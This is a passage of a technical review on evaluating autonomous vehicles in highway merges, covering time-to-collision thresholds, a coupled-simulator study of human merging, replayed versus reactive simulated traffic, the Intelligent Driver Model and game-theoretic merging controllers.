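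The same rules set much lower values when the AV is already in the lane and another vehicle cuts in. The AV must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the cut-in is above 0.94 seconds at a speed difference of 30 km/h, or 1.18 seconds at 40 km/h. These figures assume that the AV starts braking within 0.1 seconds and can decelerate at 6 m/s². For a vehicle with standing passengers, who could fall under hard braking, the value at 40 km/h rises to 2.47 seconds. The speed difference in the example is 36 km/h, so if the highway car were an ordinary AV, the limit would be about 1.1 seconds, and the rules would not require it to avoid the crash at 0.55 seconds.

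The two limits differ because one restricts how much an AV may demand of a human driver, while the other, the cut-in limit, specifies what an AV must handle when someone else merges badly. Judging a merging AV by the cut-in limit would allow it to force human drivers into emergency braking.

A threshold also needs a rule for reducing a whole trial to one value. The lowest time to collision is a common choice, but a single bad measurement can determine it. Westhofen and colleagues describe an alternative that adds up the time spent below the threshold, and another that also counts how far below it the value fell. If neither driver in the example acts, the time to collision is below the 1.5-second threshold for 0.95 seconds before the first car reaches the merge point. Westhofen and colleagues do not think any one of these methods is best for every purpose.

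*Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) calls the choice of threshold a bottleneck in this kind of safety analysis. Rather than just count near-crashes, some researchers estimate crash risk by fitting a statistical curve to the most extreme values and extending it to the point of collision. But the most influential version of this method still requires a threshold to decide which values are extreme. A sensible precaution is to fix the threshold before the test and publish the full distribution of values, so that readers can see whether a slightly different threshold would have changed the result.

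Using several measures together also helps. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at intersections, reports that the evidence increasingly favours this approach. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (Laughter, 2026) applies several measures to software that predicts where merging vehicles will go. Researchers usually judge such software by its average position error, which here was about 2.5 metres over three seconds. That is almost half the gap in the worked example, so the same error could be harmless in one merge and hide a near-crash in another. Laughter therefore also reports how often the predicted paths collide and how often they break limits on time to collision and required deceleration.

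### Four domains of interaction

All the measures so far come from the vehicles' positions and speeds, so they cannot show whether the human driver understood what the AV was doing or was frightened by it. Scarì and colleagues propose a framework with four domains, drawn from research on how people interact with robots, and pick at least one measure from each for their merging study.

| Domain | What it covers | Measure in the merging study |
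|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | How the encounter affects the driver, including trust, comfort and feeling safe | Perceived safety, which drivers report throughout the merge with buttons on the steering wheel |
| Interaction perception | Whether the driver finds the AV understandable, predictable and socially appropriate | A questionnaire after the drive about the other vehicles' intentions and behaviour |
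| Interaction effort | The mental and physical work the driver has to do | Total time spent looking at the other vehicle |
| Interaction ability | How well the AV performs the task and adapts to people | Number of collisions and percentage of merges in front |

With the buttons, researchers can link a drop in perceived safety to a particular moment, such as when the AV brakes unexpectedly. Scarì and colleagues consider them simple and unobtrusive but note that such reporting devices can distract the driver. A questionnaire does not interrupt the drive, but participants have to remember what happened over dozens of merges. Researchers could instead ask participants during the merge what the AV will do next and how sure they are. That would test more directly whether the AV's movements are readable, but it would make participants watch the AV more closely than they normally would.

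To measure looking time, Scarì and colleagues add the driver's head and eye angles to get the direction of gaze. They count a look whenever the gaze reaches the other vehicle or turns more than 50 degrees, because drivers sometimes only glance roughly towards a vehicle beside them. They assume that more looking means more mental work, which is plausible, but total looking time also tends to rise when the merge takes longer. Reporting looking time both in total and as a share of the merge's duration would help to separate mental work from the length of the merge.

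Scarì and colleagues do not intend the framework as a checklist, and its four domains overlap. Jerky movement by the AV, for example, may make it harder to understand, more tiring to deal with and more frightening. Covering all four still guards against assuming that an AV with few collisions interacts well with human drivers. Drivers can compensate for a confusing AV by watching it closely, leaving more room and braking early, and if they do this well, collisions will be rare. In the merging study, collision rates did not differ significantly between human and automated partners, but drivers spent longer looking at the AV and tended to feel less safe.

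### Comparing the AV with human drivers

Most of these measurements are hard to interpret without a comparison. If a highway driver looks at a merging AV for two seconds, a researcher cannot tell whether that is long without knowing how long the same driver looks at a merging human-driven car. Scarì and colleagues therefore had participants merge with each other as well as with the AV. They compared highway drivers facing a human with highway drivers facing the AV, and did the same for drivers on the ramp.

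A human-human baseline also accounts for the simulator's effect on collision rates. In the Delft experiment, 28 of 990 merges between two people (2.8%) ended in a collision. That rate would be extremely high on a real highway, but every trial in this simplified simulator began on a collision course. An AV with the same rate in that simulator would be doing no worse than people did, but comparing its rate with real crash statistics would make it look far more dangerous than it was.

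A researcher could also take thresholds from the baseline, for example by flagging every trial in which the human driver braked harder than in 95% of the human-human merges from the same starting conditions. This avoids using a limit from a different kind of road, but it treats normal human driving as acceptable. If human drivers in the baseline often cut in too closely, an AV that did the same would pass. The EU rules combine the two approaches. They set fixed limits for particular manoeuvres and require manufacturers to show that the AV will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

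The 18 drivers in the Delft experiment had an average age of 25. Older drivers may react more slowly or leave larger gaps, so an AV that matched the Delft baseline could still require quicker reactions or smaller gaps than they are comfortable with.

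## How human drivers settle a merge

Few researchers have studied merging with two human drivers under controlled conditions. *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) reports the final results of one such experiment, in which nine pairs of drivers made 990 merges in the Delft simulator. Researchers still use the data as a human benchmark, for example in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*.

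### Who went first

The starting positions and speeds settled who went first in most conditions. A driver with a 4-metre projected headway went first in every collision-free trial, in all nine pairs, when that driver was slower or the speeds were equal. When one driver had both the 4-metre headway and the higher speed, or the vehicles were due to arrive level but at different speeds, one driver went first in most trials but not all. The split was nearly even only when the drivers started level at equal speeds.

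To measure these effects, Siebinga and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for outcomes with two possibilities:

log-odds that the left driver goes first = −0.32 + 1.15 × projected headway − 3.41 × relative speed

The headway is in metres and the speed in metres per second. Both are positive when the left vehicle is ahead or faster. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and the general conversion is:

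probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

With a 4-metre headway at equal speeds, the log-odds are −0.32 + 4.60 = 4.28, so the left driver has about a 99% chance of going first. If that driver is also 0.8 m/s faster, the log-odds fall by 2.73 to 1.55, and the chance drops to about 82%.

Siebinga and colleagues explain that faster drivers were less likely to go first because they usually began further back. For the same projected headway, a faster vehicle has to start further back because it gains ground on the way. In the 82% case, the two vehicles are level when the drivers gain control, and the left driver is only projected to gain a 4-metre lead. In the 99% case, the left driver can already see a 4-metre lead.

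The table sorts five cases by where the left vehicle is when the drivers gain control. The chances follow from the regression.

| Left vehicle's starting position | Left vehicle's speed | Projected headway | Chance that left goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m ahead | Equal | 4 m | 99% |
| 3.8 m ahead | 0.8 m/s slower | 0 m | 92% |
| Level | 0.8 m/s faster | 4 m | 82% |
| Level | Equal | 0 m | 42% |
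| 3.8 m behind | 0.8 m/s faster | 0 m | 5% |

From a level start, an extra 0.8 m/s raises the left driver's chance of going first from 42% to 82%. But speed helps less than it would if drivers went purely by who was going to arrive first. In the last row, the vehicles would arrive together, yet the faster driver coming from behind almost always ends up second. In a later analysis of the same data, Siebinga and colleagues suggest this may be because people underestimate differences in speed or because following drivers prefer braking to accelerating. In either case, an AV's forecast that it will arrive first is not enough to predict that a human driver it is catching up with will let it through.

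The intercept of −0.32 means that the right driver went first slightly more often from an even start. The difference is small enough to be chance, and Siebinga and colleagues expect it to disappear with more participants. In the worked example, a right driver with the same 4 metres and 0.8 m/s would have a 90% chance of going first instead of 82%.

Who went first also depended on the pair of drivers, but mainly when the starting conditions did not strongly favour either one. In the most lopsided pair, the left driver's fitted chance of going first was 24% from an even start and 97% with a 4-metre headway at equal speeds.

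### How long it took and how close they came

On average, the first vehicle reached the merge point 4.9 seconds after the drivers gained control, and most pairs resolved the conflict well before then. In Siebinga and colleagues' regression, the expected conflict resolution time is about 1.6 seconds when the drivers start level at equal speeds. It falls to 0.6 seconds when the driver who goes first has a 4-metre headway.

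Merges took longer when the driver favoured by the starting conditions went second. When one driver is 0.8 m/s faster and has a 4-metre projected headway, the expected time is about 0.5 seconds if that driver goes first. It is about 1.8 seconds, over a third of the time available, if the other driver does.

The 28 collisions happened across all 11 conditions. The three conditions in which the vehicles were due to arrive side by side produced 12 collisions in 270 trials (4.4%), and the other eight produced 16 in 720 (2.2%). These counts are too small to conclude much about individual conditions, but the higher rate in those three is what we would expect if collisions are more likely when neither driver has a clear claim to go first.

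The gap at the merge was much harder to predict than the order. Siebinga and colleagues found that it averaged 4.5 metres, less than half a second of travel at 10 m/s. Within a single condition, one pair's gaps ranged from almost nothing to about 9 metres. A researcher who runs a condition once or twice may learn the usual order but little about how close the vehicles usually come.

### Blocks of constant acceleration

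Most of the speed traces consist of straight lines joined at sharp corners, often forming a triangle. A driver travelling at 10 m/s might accelerate at 1 m/s² for a second and a half, reach 11.5 m/s, and then ease off so that the speed falls back steadily. The acceleration is constant along each straight line and changes at each corner, where the driver has adjusted the pedals. Siebinga and colleagues call this *intermittent piecewise-constant control*.

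The researchers consider the straight-line segments in drivers' speed traces evidence against a common assumption in driver models and AV controllers that drivers continuously optimise. Suppose a driver wants to stay at 10 m/s without colliding, and their dislike of a speed error grows with its square. Whenever the other car moves, the best acceleration changes slightly. A driver who kept recalculating would adjust the pedal all the time, and the speed would follow a smooth curve. Random errors would make that curve ragged but would not turn it into a few straight lines.

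Siebinga and colleagues think the drivers were *satisficing*, a term they take from the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficing driver picks a plan that is good enough and keeps to it until it stops working, then looks for another.

The evidence is strong against continuous optimisation but weaker against optimisation in general. Siebinga and colleagues allow that drivers may partly optimise when they replan. A driver who calculated the best constant acceleration every second or two would also produce traces with straight lines and corners, and so might one who recalculated constantly but disliked moving the pedal. The shape of the traces alone can't distinguish these drivers from ones who satisfice.

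Similar patterns appear outside merging. *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (2017) reports that a small number of stepwise adjustments, each lasting about 0.4 seconds or less, was enough to reconstruct recorded human steering quite exactly. The number of adjustments depends partly on how heavily the researchers smooth the signal, because smoothing removes small peaks.

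*How human drivers control their vehicle* describes drivers who pick an acceleration at an "action point" and hold it until the next one. In the Delft account, something triggers a new decision, whereas this paper treats most action points as happening for no particular reason and models many of them as random. If drivers replan when their plan stops working, an AV could prompt them to reconsider by making a clear movement. But if the timing is mostly random, a driver may carry on for a while after the AV has made its intention obvious, and the AV should not treat that as a refusal.

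Many Delft drivers accelerated or braked the moment they gained control. In most of the merges without a collision, one driver's first move was to speed up and the other's was to slow down. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that the drivers had formed matching ideas about who would go first while watching both vehicles in the tunnel. By contrast, drivers in a pilot study could see only their own vehicle in the tunnel, and they accelerated as soon as they came out because they expected another vehicle to appear.

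In some of the evenly balanced trials, the right driver braked briefly, then changed plan, accelerated and went first. The braking could easily look like an offer to yield, and if the other driver had already begun to respond, both had to correct. Siebinga and colleagues report that such misunderstandings between people ended in either a collision or a moderate correction, with no driver coming to a complete stop.

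The drivers also differed in how much they adjusted their speed. In one pair, the left driver made nearly all the speed changes and the right driver barely reacted. Another driver adjusted only when going second. In a third pair, both drivers always adjusted, and the one due to arrive second usually did more. An AV that yields readily would merge smoothly with the passive drivers, and an AV that holds its speed would merge smoothly with drivers who make all the adjustments. Testing either AV only with the drivers who suit it would overstate how well it merges.

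### How far the simulator results apply to real roads

The regression's coefficients are unlikely to hold on a real ramp, even if drivers there weigh position and speed in a similar way, because a 4-metre lead matters less at 30 m/s than at the simulator's 10 m/s.

The participants were also young, and Siebinga and colleagues expect real merging to be more variable than their results, because participants saw the road from above and did not steer. The collision rate may not generalize either. In Scarì and colleagues' later experiment, where the merging driver had to cross a lane marking, about 1% of merges between two people ended in a collision.

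Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out right of way may have exaggerated the effect of the starting conditions. A highway driver who is 2 metres behind but has priority might well refuse to yield.

Siebinga and colleagues looked for signs that the drivers had learned their partner's habits over the 110 merges and found none after the practice trials. Most of the paired drivers already knew each other, which could have made them more courteous than strangers. The only penalty for a collision was a short wait, which may have made them take more risks.

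In real traffic, one driver often notices the conflict before the other. The shared start in the simulator probably made it easier for the drivers' first moves to match.

Nobody had checked the simulator behaviour against recorded traffic when the final results appeared. Siebinga and colleagues are nonetheless confident that the pattern of constant acceleration also occurs in real traffic, partly because an earlier study found it in truck drivers on real roads. That is reasonable for how people use the pedals, but there is less reason to expect the same percentages for who goes first.

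### "Rude" and "courteous" drivers

In recorded traffic, strangers merge under priority rules and face real consequences, but the causes of their behaviour are harder to identify. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* analyses 1,077 merges at the Chinese on-ramp in the INTERACTION dataset and classifies 288 as rude and the rest as courteous.

A merge starts when the merging car's left front wheel crosses the line and ends when the centre of the car is on the line. The researchers call a merge rude if the highway vehicle directly ahead of the merging car at the end was behind it at the start, because the highway driver must have passed the merging car during the merge. Otherwise they call it courteous.

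In the rude merges, the merging car travelled an average of 27.5 metres between the two moments, compared with 18.4 metres in the courteous ones. It slowed down, sometimes almost to a stop, as the highway vehicle drew alongside, then accelerated and moved in behind it. Rude merges also happened more often near the end of the ramp. The researchers suggest that courtesy may improve traffic efficiency.

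Starting conditions alone can determine whether a driver is labelled rude or courteous. If a merging car is travelling at 3 m/s, a highway driver one metre behind it at 6 m/s will draw level in a third of a second and would have to brake very hard to stay behind. A driver 12 metres behind at 4 m/s would take 12 seconds to draw level and can let the car in by doing almost nothing. The first driver will probably count as rude and the second as courteous, even if they are equally considerate.

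In the 2023 preprint of the Delft results, Siebinga and colleagues describe starting positions and speeds as a substantial confounding factor in this kind of study. They take a milder position in the published 2024 version, where they accept that driving style plays an important part in real traffic and caution against calling a driver rude merely for overtaking.

The Delft experiment shows that starting conditions can determine the merging order without any difference in driving style, but its design left little room for style to appear. Every driver had the same instructions and the same penalty, and none had right of way. Even so, some drivers consistently adjusted much more than others. Style may have affected how much each driver adjusted, and labeling drivers by the final order would miss this.

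The difference in merging distance is also weak evidence that courtesy improves efficiency overall. A merging car that has to wait for another to pass will spend longer near the line, whatever the other driver's motives. Merging distance also doesn't include the delay to traffic behind a driver who brakes to make room.

A fairer comparison would match highway drivers who started at the same distance and relative speed, and observe each driver in several merges. Traffic recordings rarely show the same driver merging repeatedly. From a single merge, neither a researcher nor an AV can tell whether a driver is habitually pushy or was just badly placed to yield.

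### Yielding or changing lanes

Holley and colleagues counted how often highway drivers changed lanes near a merging vehicle, using their own roadside-lidar recordings from the United States and the German exiD dataset. They included drivers who were directly behind a merging vehicle and within 60 metres of it for more than five seconds.

| | Changed lanes | Stayed in lane | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
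| United States | 80 | 3,331 | 2.3% |
| Germany | 55 | 647 | 7.8% |

Some of the drivers who stayed in lane presumably braked or eased off the accelerator, but others may have held their speed or accelerated, and the count does not separate them. It therefore does not show that nearly 98% of American highway drivers slow down for merging vehicles.

The count may also miss the most considerate drivers, because someone who sees a car on the ramp from far away and changes lanes early may never spend five seconds within 60 metres of it. The German rate is more than three times the American one, but the figures do not establish why. German drivers may be more willing to move over, or the next lane may have been emptier at the German sites.

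Lane changes can be common at a busy ramp even if each driver rarely makes one. *Interaction-aware Lane-Changing Early Warning System in Congested Traffic* (2025) uses the same Chinese on-ramp as the study of rude and courteous drivers. From about 95 minutes of video showing 10,359 vehicles, the researchers extracted 173 complete lane changes that highway vehicles made under the influence of merging traffic, or nearly two a minute.

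An AV on the ramp can easily misread a highway driver who plans to move over. That driver has no need to slow down, so until the car starts to drift sideways, it moves like the car of a driver who refuses to yield. If the AV brakes in response, it may give up a gap that was about to open.

It is also hard to predict who will move over. Holley and colleagues tried two lane-change models but could not find one setting of either model that worked well for both drivers who stayed in their lane and drivers who moved. They suggest that the models may lack relevant information about the situation, or that drivers in similar circumstances make different choices.

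## Simulating the other driver with gap-acceptance and game-theoretic models

Researchers need software to drive the other vehicle if they want to run thousands of merges without thousands of volunteers. The simplest option is an open-loop test, which replays a recording of a real driver, so the highway vehicle moves the same way whatever the AV does. In a closed-loop test, the other vehicle reacts to the AV. Researchers calculate that reaction with a driver model, which is a mathematical or computational description of how people drive.

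### Replaying a recorded driver

Replay works well while the AV behaves like the driver it has replaced, but causes problems when the AV behaves differently. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactSim-Bench* that if the AV copied that driver exactly, replayed traffic would be as close to real driving as a simulation can get.

Suppose a driver in a recording merged at 25 m/s, 16 metres ahead of a highway car also travelling at 25 m/s. In a simulation, an AV enters at the same place and moment, but at 19 m/s, and accelerates at 1 m/s². The highway car, replayed from the recording, holds its speed and hits the AV from behind four seconds later. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked gently, at 2 m/s², would have stayed nearly 5 metres clear. The time to collision on entry is 2.7 seconds, just above the 2.5-second minimum calculated from the European Union's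 values for reaction time and braking at this speed difference. The test therefore records a crash even though the AV merged acceptably.

Replay can also make a bad AV look better than it is. In another recording, the driver on the ramp accelerates early, and the highway driver responds by braking from 30 to 24 m/s over three seconds, which opens up 9 metres. The AV under test hesitates on the ramp, gives no sign that it will go first, and cuts across at the last moment. The replayed car still brakes, because it did so in the recording. A real driver might well have held 30 m/s and left the AV no room.

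*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often replayed traffic produces false crashes. Four driving systems went through 656 simulated episodes, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive vehicles, which kept to their recorded path and speed until something blocked them, and then braked. Collisions that were not the AV's fault ended 195 episodes with replay, but only 9 with reactive vehicles. Almost all of those replay collisions were rear-end, and only 6% came after the AV had braked hard. The evidence that replay hides an AV's own mistakes is much weaker. Collisions that were the AV's fault rose from 113 with replay to 139 with reactive vehicles, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

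The rule for assigning fault in these tests would not suit a merge. Under this rule, the AV is at fault unless it is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. An AV that merged at 20 m/s right in front of a car traveling at 30 m/s would therefore not be at fault for the crash.

Zhang and colleagues built 2,636 scenarios in which an AV departs from the recording, for example by merging at a different place, in a way that calls for other vehicles to respond. When they replayed the other vehicles' recorded motion, at least one vehicle hit the AV in 83% of the scenarios. Because they chose scenarios that call for a response, this figure doesn't measure how often replay fails in ordinary driving. It is more relevant to merging tests, because researchers choose contested merges for much the same reason.

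Reactive vehicles also introduce errors. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares driving software trained among reactive vehicles with software trained among replayed ones. Software trained among reactive vehicles had fewer collisions in the first second of a run, but software trained among replayed vehicles did better between four and six seconds. A plausible reason is that simulated drivers become less realistic as their small errors accumulate, which cannot happen in a recording. Training with an equal mix of the two gave the most robust results.

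### Gap acceptance and the Intelligent Driver Model

The oldest idea about merging drivers is *gap acceptance*, in which each driver merges when the available gap exceeds a personal minimum, the critical gap. Critical gaps vary between people, so modellers draw them from a distribution. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (Kang and Rakha, 2020) describes an influential version that uses a lognormal distribution. The logarithm of the critical gap follows a bell curve, so no driver has a negative minimum. If, for illustration, the median critical gap is 30 metres and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.4, 16% of drivers would accept a gap of 20 metres and 84% would accept one of 45 metres.

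A gap-acceptance model describes only the merging driver's decision to accept or reject a gap. It does not describe how that driver adjusts speed beforehand or how the highway driver responds. It can therefore be used to simulate the other driver when the AV is on the highway, but not when the AV is on the ramp.

For the highway driver, most simulators use a car-following model. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives a vehicle's acceleration at every moment:

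acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ − (s* ÷ s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv ÷ (2√(ab))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. On an empty road only the first two terms in the bracket matter, and the vehicle accelerates at up to a, but more gently as it nears v₀. The last term represents braking and depends on how the actual gap compares with the desired gap s*. This desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, the speed multiplied by a following time T, and an extra margin for closing in on a slower vehicle. The constant b is the deceleration the driver finds comfortable.

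The extra margin produces the behaviour that Treiber and colleagues call intelligent. A simulated driver approaching a stationary obstacle brakes less than necessary while the situation is comfortable and more than necessary in an emergency. If stopping in time requires twice the comfortable deceleration, the driver brakes at four times the comfortable level until the situation is under control again.

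Treiber and colleagues restricted the model to vehicles following one another in a single lane, and a merge breaks that restriction. Holley and colleagues used a standstill distance of 2 metres, a following time of 1.6 seconds, a = 0.73 m/s², b = 1.67 m/s² and a desired speed of 33.3 m/s. With those values and an open road ahead, the highway car in the acceptable merge from the replay example is accelerating at 0.5 m/s² just before the AV enters. When the AV appears 16 metres in front of it, the desired gap becomes 110 metres and the equation gives a braking rate of about 34 m/s², more than three times what tyres can manage on a dry road.

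A simulator would cap the braking at the car's limit, so the car would brake as hard as it could where a person would have slowed gently. A researcher who judged the AV by how hard it made others brake would then fail it. A driver simulated with the plain model also ignores the AV until it is in the lane, so the driver can neither make room early nor close the gap to keep the AV out. Holley and colleagues avoid this with a merge-reactive version, in which the driver responds to the car on the ramp as well as the car ahead.

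The choice of model can change which AV scores best. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) scored driving software out of 100 for safety, comfort and progress, first among IDM vehicles and then among vehicles controlled by a neural network. On the harder scenarios, PDM-Hybrid, a largely rule-based planner, beat Diffusion-Planner, a learned one, by 76 to 69 in IDM traffic but lost by 67 to 76 in neural-network traffic. Even a replay of the original human drive, in ordinary scenarios, scored only 76 among IDM vehicles, compared with 94 among the neural-network ones.

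This suggests that IDM vehicles respond to human driving differently from the original drivers. It does not prove that the second ranking is right, because Diffusion-Planner and the simulated drivers are similar kinds of neural network and may therefore be unusually compatible.

### Merging as a game

Gap-acceptance and car-following models do not explain how two drivers settle who goes first. Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, argued that the merging car and the highway car affect each other and that a model should treat them jointly. He described the merge as a game in which each driver predicts what the other will do and chooses the action that is best for themselves, and he compared the model with video of real merges.

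A small game with invented payoffs illustrates this. Each cell lists the merging driver's payoff first and the highway driver's second.

| | Highway driver goes | Highway driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver goes** | −11, −11 | 3, 1 |
| **Merging driver yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If both drivers go, they nearly crash, and if both yield, they waste time and still have to decide who goes first. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither driver would gain by changing only their own choice. "Merging driver goes, highway driver yields" is one, because the merging driver would drop from 3 to 0 by yielding and the highway driver would drop from 1 to −11 by going. By the same reasoning, "merging driver yields, highway driver goes" is another.

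Both equilibria are stable and the payoffs favour neither, so two rational drivers who know the whole payoff table still do not know who should go first. Both will go if each aims for the equilibrium that suits them better.

In a third equilibrium, the drivers choose at random. If the other driver goes with probability q, going is worth 3(1 − q) − 11q on average and yielding is worth q. These are equal when q is 20%. If both drivers go with that probability, they settle the order at the first attempt in 32% of merges, both yield in 64% and both go in 4%. Each gets an average of 0.2, which is less than the 1 a driver gets by yielding to one who goes.

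Different payoffs would change these percentages, but if two drivers choose independently with the same probability of yielding, exactly one of them will yield at most half the time. The Delft drivers did better because they had usually seen who was ahead, which a game can represent in its payoffs. Suppose the merging vehicle has a clear lead, so the highway driver would have to accelerate hard to pass, and the payoff for passing falls from 3 to −1. Yielding is then better for the highway driver whatever the merging driver does, and only one equilibrium remains.

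Much of the later work tried to find realistic payoffs. Kang and Rakha criticise Kita's game for assuming that drivers have perfect information and that speeds stay constant during the merge. They describe how Liu and colleagues (2007) gave the two drivers different aims. The merging driver wants to spend as little time as possible in the acceleration lane without taking undue risks, and the highway driver wants to keep a steady speed. Liu and colleagues then fitted the model in two nested steps. The inner step finds the equilibrium for a given set of payoffs, and the outer step adjusts the payoffs until the equilibria match what drivers did. One difficulty is that real merging drivers often stay in the lane to reach highway speed, even when they could leave sooner.

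In Kang and Rakha's 2017 game, the merging driver can change lane, wait for the highway vehicle to pass, or speed up towards a gap further ahead. The highway driver can yield or block. Neither driver knows what the other has chosen. Kang and Rakha leave out moving over, which was how the highway driver gave way in Kita's game, reasoning that drivers who move over mostly do so before the interaction begins.

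If a model solves the merging game afresh at each moment, its predicted decision can flip back and forth when the payoffs are close. Kang and Rakha's 2020 model carries payoffs over from earlier rounds, so a small change no longer reverses the decision. This is closer to how the Delft drivers behaved, since they tended to stick to a plan. The model predicted about 86% of choices correctly in the NGSIM recordings, but drivers in those recordings rarely competed for a gap, so a model that always predicted cooperation might also have scored well.

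Arbis and Dixit (2019) allow for mistakes by using *quantal response equilibrium*, in which drivers usually pick the better action but sometimes misjudge which one is better. In the common form that Holley and colleagues describe, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(payoff ÷ β), where a larger β means more mistakes. If one of two actions has a payoff 1 higher than the other, a driver with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a driver with β = 0.25 picks it 98% of the time. Allowing for mistakes makes simulated drivers less uniform, but when mistakes are rare, the game above still has one equilibrium for each order.

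A merging game also can't fully simulate the other driver, because it determines whether the highway driver yields but not how gently or sharply they slow down. To simulate whole merges, Kang and Rakha had to add a car-following model and a rule that turns each decision into an acceleration.

### A controller that expects people to make room

Researchers had used driver models of this family to simulate traffic, and in 2016 they began using them in the AV itself. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued that AVs were defensive and hard to read because they treated other cars as moving obstacles to avoid. They proposed an interaction-aware controller, which takes the human driver's likely response into account when planning.

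It needs a *reward function* for the human, a formula that scores how much a driver would like a given outcome. Sadigh and colleagues estimated it from examples of human driving by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for the reward that would make the observed driving the best choice. Typical ingredients are making progress, keeping to the lane and staying away from other cars. The controller then solves one problem inside another:

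predicted response = the human plan with the highest human reward, given the AV's plan

chosen AV plan = the plan with the highest AV reward, given the predicted response to it

The AV carries out the start of its plan, looks at what the human has done and calculates again.

An AV on a ramp that treats the highway driver's speed as fixed will predict a collision if it goes first, so it merges behind. With the nested calculation, it predicts that a driver who wants to avoid a collision will brake, so it merges in front. Sadigh and colleagues illustrate both cases for a lane change. Their controller also produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed, such as backing up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. How people react to the controller has to be tested with participants.

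The calculation relies on a strong simplification to avoid an endless loop in which the human's action depends on the AV's, which in turn depends on the human's. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) describes the usual simplification, a *leader-follower game* in which the AV moves first and the human observes and responds. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) likewise assumes that people respond as best they can to the AV's plan instead of working out an equilibrium.

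Assuming that one driver is the leader removes the ambiguity in the go-or-yield game. If the merging AV is the leader and commits to going, the highway driver's best response is to yield, and the AV gets a payoff of 3. But this assumption lets the AV decide the outcome, and a highway driver who also expects to be the leader will go too.

A full dynamic game, in which both drivers keep trying to influence each other, would be more realistic. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) explains that AVs could not simply solve one because the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the scene. Two cars, each with two position coordinates, a speed and a heading, have eight such quantities between them. Dividing each quantity into 20 steps gives about 26 billion combinations.

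A controller that predicts people will brake for it may exploit them. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a penalty to the controller's objective for inconveniencing the human driver. This can stop an AV from forcing its way in to save half a second, but it does not help when the AV wrongly predicts how the driver will react.

### Estimating whether this driver will yield

A single reward function describes an average driver, but the highway driver beside the AV may be more stubborn than average, or not looking. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes an AV that estimates the individual driver's style or attention during the encounter. The AV can also probe, for instance by inching forward to see how the driver responds. Its controller rewards each action for progress and for how much it should reduce the AV's uncertainty about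 the driver. On a ramp, though, the highway driver may mistake a probe for a decision to merge.

Leader-follower controllers for forced merges frame the question as whether the highway driver will act as a leader, and insist, or as a follower, and yield. Li and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on forced merging, use a finer scale from social psychology called *social value orientation*. It describes how much weight people give to their own reward and to other people's:

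| Type of driver | Weight on own reward | Weight on others' reward |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 |
| Prosocial | ½ | ½ |
| Egoistic | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive | ½ | −½ |

Drivers also differ in how they weigh safety, travel time and a smooth ride. The AV initially treats all driver types as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after each movement.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the highway driver is either cooperative or selfish. In each time step, a cooperative driver eases off with probability 0.6 and a selfish one with probability 0.2. The AV starts by assigning each type a probability of 50%. If the driver eases off once, the probability of "cooperative" rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If the driver eases off again in the next step, it rises to 90%.

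This method is fairer than labelling drivers by who went first, because it considers what each type would do from the same positions and speeds. It can still misjudge a driver who has a reason that the model does not include. For example, a selfish driver who slows for a queue that the AV cannot see will look cooperative. Li and colleagues' AV learns from what the driver has done, but its predictions of what the driver will do next do not change with the plan it is considering, unlike those of Sadigh and colleagues.

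These controllers date from 2016 to 2023. Research has since shifted towards simulated drivers that learn their behaviour from recordings, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues and of Peng and colleagues, but the older ideas are still in use. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) describes an AV that tries to persuade a human driver at a simulated intersection to let it go first. The AV may choose only plans with at most a 2% predicted chance of breaking the safety limits, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on its model of the human. In November 2026, the reactive vehicles in Li and colleagues' AETHER still braked according to the IDM. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their traffic behaves like real drivers.

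### Do drivers need to be rational for the models to work?

Merging games and reward-based controllers assume that drivers choose the action with the highest payoff, or nearly the highest. The blocks of constant acceleration in the Delft data are evidence against continuous optimisation. Siebinga and colleagues argue that they are also evidence against noisy optimisation, in which drivers optimise with random errors.

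They see less of a problem for games like Kita's, which treat the merge as one decision and don't describe how drivers use the pedals. The strong effect of starting positions and speeds in their experiment is consistent with Kita's model. It also means that giving simulated drivers different preferences should affect which driver goes first mainly when starting positions and speeds don't clearly favor either one.

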